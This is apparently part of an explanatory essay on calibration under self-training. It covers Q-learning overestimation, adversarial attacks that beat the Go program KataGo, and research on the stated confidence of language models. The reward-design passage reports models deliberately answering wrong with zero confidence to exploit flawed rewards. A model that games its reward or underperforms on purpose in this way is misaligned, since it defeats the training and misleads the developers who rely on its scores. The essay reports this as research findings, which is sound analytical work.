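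*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a lower bound on how much the highest estimated action value overshoots the true value, whatever the source of the errors. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least 0.5.

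Hado van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning (2010), keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. When the errors in the two sets are independent, an overestimate that gets an action chosen doesn't also raise the value assigned to it. In the example with two worthless actions, the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0, the correct value.

If the actions' true values differ, the double estimator underestimates the higher one. Suppose the true values are 1 and 0, with the same noise of +1 or −1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.25, which is too high. The double estimator picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out that users can't control the size of either error, and proposes a method with a setting that adjusts it.

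Double DQN, a popular version of double Q-learning for neural networks, chooses an action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy. The two networks share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only partly correcting overestimation.

A learner that overestimates an action's value and acts on that estimate will often correct it, because the rewards are lower than predicted. A learner that uses only old records can't do this. Even a learner that keeps acting may spread the overestimate to other situations before correcting it, and nothing prompts it to try actions it has undervalued.

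### A Go program certain of winning a lost game

An opponent as strong as the learner should punish its mistakes, so self-play might solve this problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. It learns those probabilities from the results of games against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

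Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, and it learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

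They then trained another attacker against the protected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. This one lures KataGo into forming a large loop of stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, it still won 72%, though over only 50 games.

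The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. A human expert learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning probability at above 99% for most of the game. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Its forecasts were much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

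KataGo could be well calibrated in self-play despite this. Suppose one self-play position in 100,000 contained a dangerous loop, and KataGo estimated a 99% chance of winning there but always lost. Those positions would add about 0.00001 to its expected calibration error. But if an opponent steered every game into such a position, KataGo's estimates would almost always be wrong. These results are not evidence that its estimates are poor in ordinary games.

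Self-play can preserve such an error in the same way as a self-confirming equilibrium. When both players wrongly evaluate a loop as safe, neither tries to capture it. As a result, few games have outcomes that contradict the evaluation.

### Adding the missing positions

If rare positions were the whole problem, adding them to the training data should solve it. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made loop positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

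The second defense alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New attacks beat all three defenses.

| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
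|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

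The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round version, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the loop attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the program searched 16 times as much.

The nine-round experiment is the strongest evidence that missing data is only part of the explanation. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, so its training data included many loops. It learned to beat every earlier attacker in the series, but small changes in the size of the loop or the stones inside it could still fool it, even though people find these variations no harder to handle.

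Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness and that self-play is a likely candidate. They didn't train a comparable program without self-play, so their experiments don't establish that self-play is responsible. The weakness could come from neural networks more generally.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests why it misjudged some groups of stones. Players often judge whether a group is safe by looking at the points around its enclosed spaces. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. Loops are very rare in the training data, so the network probably applies a rule it learned from ordinary groups. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the previously misjudged positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because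 there are too many combinations to cover by hand.

KataGo released new transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary analysis, and we can't infer from it how the networks would do against an attacker trained to beat them. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could still beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The article includes no record of games against the new networks.

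A more widely reported human victory is weaker evidence about blind spots. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by protecting that lead with careful play, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

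A more general remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents, including some that look for the learner's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be more robust than ordinary self-play, but it needs more computation. In the nine-round experiment, most of the computation went into finding the positions that KataGo needed to train on, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

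## Whether language models trained on their own outputs stay calibrated

KataGo learned from its own games, but the rules of Go decided who had won each one. Language models also learn from text they have generated, and sometimes nothing outside the model shows whether that text is right. Developers use three kinds of training loop:

- **Checked answers.** The model answers questions from a fixed set, and an outside check, such as an answer key or a software test, scores the answers.
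- **Self-scored answers.** The model also judges the answers, for example by a majority vote among its own attempts.
- **Self-written questions.** The model writes the questions too.

People often ask a language model how sure it is, but no theorem in the earlier sections guarantees that its answer is calibrated. Those theorems cover intervals, prediction sets and exact posteriors, whereas a model states its confidence as text. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, and the models trained in them have at most eight billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to much larger commercial systems.

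### Forecasts scored against real outcomes

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat responses that earned a high reward. In one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model responds to the same question several times, and each response gets an advantage of

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

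In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether training a model on its own outputs can teach it to forecast uncertain events. The model gave a probability between 1% and 99% that an event would happen. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. On average, the true probability earns the highest reward, so the model should learn to state it.

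They compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first was GRPO without that division. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each reward with a prediction from a separately trained model.

One experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of a "yes". The other trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on laboratory results to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The model was tested on genes that were not in its training data.

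| Method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO pushed forecasts to 99% for categories with a true probability above 50% and to 1% for the rest. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so events forecast at 99% happened only about 75% of the time. This 24-point gap accounts for the ECE. Accuracy was unaffected because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

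### Why dividing by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence

GRPO scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's two forecasts are 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores 0.13 higher than the 70% forecast. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores 0.41 lower. On average, the 80% forecast scores about 0.03 lower, so the model should learn to forecast 70%.

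In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every pair of unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The 80% forecast gets +1 in seven cases out of ten and −1 in the other three, for an average of +0.4. This removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong, so the model learns to prefer 80% to 70%, and then, by the same calculation, 90% to 80%.

Larger groups have the same problem. Let p be the true probability and q a forecast. Bereket and Leskovec show that in a large group, the expected advantage of q is approximately

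p × (log q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (log(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecasts cluster around a value m with a small standard deviation s. Then σ₁ is about s/m and σ₀ is about s/(1 − m). The effect of raising a forecast slightly above m is proportional to

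- p/m − (1 − p)/(1 − m) without the division, which is zero when m = p;
- (2p − 1)/s with the division, which doesn't depend on m.

With the division, the model keeps raising its forecasts if p is above one half, and keeps lowering them if p is below one half, until they reach the limit. If the forecasts are evenly spread at the start, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no bias. The bias appears as the model settles on a narrower range, which matches the simulations by Bereket and Leskovec.

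All four methods learned from forecasts the model had sampled itself, and three of them stayed calibrated, so learning from one's own outputs does not by itself cause overconfidence. But this was a mild test of adaptive data collection, because the questions and outcomes came from a fixed dataset. Unlike a bandit learner, the model saw the outcome of every question regardless of its forecast.

The GRPO result on genes also comes from a model that kept training after its validation score began to fall. Developers monitoring that score would probably have stopped earlier.

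### Rewards that ignore confidence

In mathematics and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model gives it with 60% or 99% confidence.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with this reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy rose more, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the ECE of confidence computed from the model's word probabilities fell from 0.461 to 0.370.

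Whether training harmed calibration here depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues say that calibration got worse, because they focus on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five sets of problems, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence computed from word probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for confidence that the model stated in words. Some reported values exceed the total ECE, which their formula doesn't allow, so they probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.

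They also argue that the reward itself leads to certainty, because a model maximises its expected accuracy by always giving one correct response. But a model that divides its probability among several correct responses has the same expected accuracy, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring it.

Removing GRPO's division doesn't solve this problem. When Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, accuracy still rose while the model got steadily worse at giving higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. They measured this ranking but not the ECE.

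Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also left out the division in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Models trained only for correctness were generally more overconfident than models whose reward depended on their stated confidence. The division mattered so much in the forecasting experiments because the reward there already favoured honest probabilities.

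### Rewarding honest confidence

Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for both accuracy and calibration in 2025, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give it as

correct − (q − correct)²,

where q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

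If the model has probability p of being right, it maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of q = p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the reward favors accurate answers as well as calibrated confidence.

Small changes to this formula can reward deliberate failure. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt scores −p(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, the highest possible score. If the formula keeps the reward for correctness but doubles the penalty, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence.

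Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 (3B). They made the reading questions harder by removing some of the accompanying background texts.

| Reward | Average for an honest attempt | Accuracy, easy reading questions | Accuracy, hard reading questions | Accuracy, easy DeepMath problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | p² | 63% | 20% | 51% |
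| Correctness minus twice the penalty | p(2p − 1) | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Brier penalty only | −p(1 − p) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems, so a model doesn't always exploit a badly designed reward. Accuracy can also fall when the reward removes the incentive to fail. One such reward, which penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%.

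### What calibration rewards achieve

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight sets of general questions. Their method, CalibSFT, adds a stage before the reinforcement learning.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | General questions: accuracy | General questions: ECE |
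|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics without lowering accuracy. The improvement only partly carried over to general questions, where even the best model's confidence was off by 18 points on average.

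Others have found that RLCR reduces accuracy. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on AIME24 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, measured a smaller drop in accuracy across five mathematical benchmarks, from 62.1% to 61.0%. They found that changing the weight of the Brier penalty mostly traded accuracy against calibration.

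In their comparison, RLCR also had a higher ECE than GRPO (0.189 versus 0.130). However, they took RLCR's confidence from its stated answers and GRPO's from a small network trained to read the model's internal state, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

The alternative rewards the model for being much more confident at promising points in its reasoning than at unpromising ones. The model trained this way reached 61.8% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091.

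Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the two goals. When a model is overconfident, a change that raises its accuracy tends to raise its confidence too, while better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies one reward to the words of the reasoning and answer, and another to the words that state the confidence. Across the five benchmarks, it reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without this separation.

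Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in its group. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With equal weights and a large group, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model then minimises its average penalty by stating a confidence of 0.85, although its true probability of being right is 0.7.

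A further objection is that a model may never learn which confidence it should state, because it is rewarded only for the values it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. The paper proves that training pushes a model towards each value in proportion to how often the model already states it.

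For example, suppose the correct confidence is 40%, and the model states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other. The push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often. The clinic that gave up on drug B had a similar problem, although this model still occasionally states the better value.

CalibSFT addresses this by first training the model on examples that cover the full range of confidence. It takes 50 answers to each question and scores each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each answer's target confidence is the average of its score and the model's success rate on that question. As the table shows, this improved RLCR on both kinds of question. Four other calibration rewards also had a lower ECE after the same initial training.

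Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to sets of answers, each with its own confidence. For one patient, the model gave tuberculosis a 40% chance and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. On medical cases, the model's sets of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

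### Training only on answers judged correct

In a simpler form of self-training that uses no rewards, the model writes several answers and developers train it further on the ones judged correct. The martingale argument doesn't cover this kind of selection, because it requires the analyst to keep every outcome.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The training set includes only the 70 right answers, so every answer in it is correct even though the model gave each one 70% confidence.

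A gambler could test the model's confidence by multiplying her wealth by 1.3 after each right answer and by 0.3 after each wrong one. Over all 100 answers, the average multiplier is 1. If she sees only the retained answers, which are all right, her wealth passes 20 times its starting value after 12 answers, and she would reject the model even though it is calibrated. A model that learned its confidence from the retained answers would become overconfident.

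Developers can still choose which answers the model should imitate, provided it learns confidence from all of its answers. CalibSFT trains the model's reasoning on right answers only, but trains its stated confidence on both right and wrong answers. RLCR also keeps the wrong answers, because it scores each one.

Selection does more damage when the model also selects which of its answers to train on. If it gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins 59% of votes among eight attempts, the right one wins 17%, and the rest are ties. Training on the winning answers therefore tends to make the wrong one more common, so it wins more often in the next round. Agreement among the attempts also rises, which people often take as a sign that an answer is reliable.

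### Measuring self-improvement against a model that did not train

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own outputs for three rounds and gave an untrained copy the same tests as a control. When they asked the untrained copy 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one answer each time, it seemed to have learned six and forgotten nine. Most of these false changes arose because the software processed many requests together, which slightly altered the calculations. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 answers reduced the false changes to one.

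A common measure of new ability counts problems that the original model never solved and the trained model solved at least once. By that measure, an untrained copy of the original model appeared to gain 7 of 25 competition problems. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains, but the false-gain rate under this stricter rule was still 5.8% over 110 comparisons between untrained copies.

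Xu and colleagues therefore combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 answers per problem, and tested each trained model's success rate against the combined results. When they treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test detected no gains.

They then compared self-training with training on a stronger model's answers. Of the 22 competition problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on the stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 in each run, while self-training improved results on at most two. On the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

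Self-training also made the model worse at many problems. The test used 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, chosen so that losses would be easy to detect. After training on answers that matched an answer key, the model lost 106 problems that it had previously solved more than half the time, although its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. After training on majority-vote answers, it lost 88. An untrained model would appear to lose about eight.

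Another experiment used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The vote was right about 77% of the time at first, but all three runs eventually collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the final collapse, and agreement among the attempts also rose, so a developer who watched only the vote would have thought that training was going well. By then, 47% of the model's test answers already ran past the length limit, and one update later 96% did.

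These results concern success rates, not stated confidence, but studies of calibration could use the same kind of control. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME once, with 50% confidence in every answer. Its measured ECE would average about 0.07 by chance alone.

### Revising answers without an outside check

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over rounds of self-improvement. Two models, Llama-2-7B and a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length, answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then criticised and revised their own answers. Huang and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with each round, and that by the fifth round both models' high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start.

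Most of these experiments changed only the text the model was responding to, so they don't show what happens when a model trains on its own answers. Fine-tuning on another group's dataset improved calibration for the older Llama model but worsened it for the reasoning model.

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the confidence by temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They recommend in their abstract doing this after every round, but in their results a single correction after the last round gave a much lower ECE. Correcting after every round left the ECE fairly high, and for Llama-2 it was higher than with no correction.

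They suggest that each new revision weakens the previous correction. That explains why correcting only at the start fails, but it doesn't fully explain why repeated correction fails, since that also ends with a correction. The earlier corrections may have changed the later answers in a way the final one couldn't repair. The experiment tested only two models and one method of correction, so it can't settle the question.

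### When the model also writes the questions

A model that writes its own questions can avoid the topics on which it would be wrong. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models each write 1,000 questions without examples. By a standard measure of variety, the two most varied sets contained only about 11 or 12 distinct kinds of question. When the generator could draw on a whole set of examples, the figure rose to 29.

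In self-play, the question writer also tends to return to material the model has already mastered. Yu and colleagues warn that biases in the first examples can grow over successive rounds without showing up in ordinary test scores.

Errors in the labels limit progress as well. Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two language models for mathematics on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's accuracy had risen from 37.1% to 40.3%, and the larger model's from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds brought little gain or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to accumulated labelling errors.

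Labelling is harder for tasks such as creative writing, which have no answer key. Yu and colleagues tested models as judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 preferred the better response 54% of the time, which is close to chance, and 75% of the time when given written criteria.

None of these experiments measured whether the models' stated confidence was calibrated. A model could be well calibrated on the questions it writes but poorly on those users ask, just as KataGo's estimates could be good in self-play but wrong against an attacker.

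Checking a model's calibration against its own labels can hide a large error. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, and states 80% confidence whenever it does. If the answer key comes from a majority vote of the model's own answers, that wrong answer counts as correct, so the model appears to be right 80% of the time and its confidence seems perfectly calibrated. It is actually right at most 20% of the time. Developers can catch this error only if they test the model on that kind of question and check its answer against an independent source.
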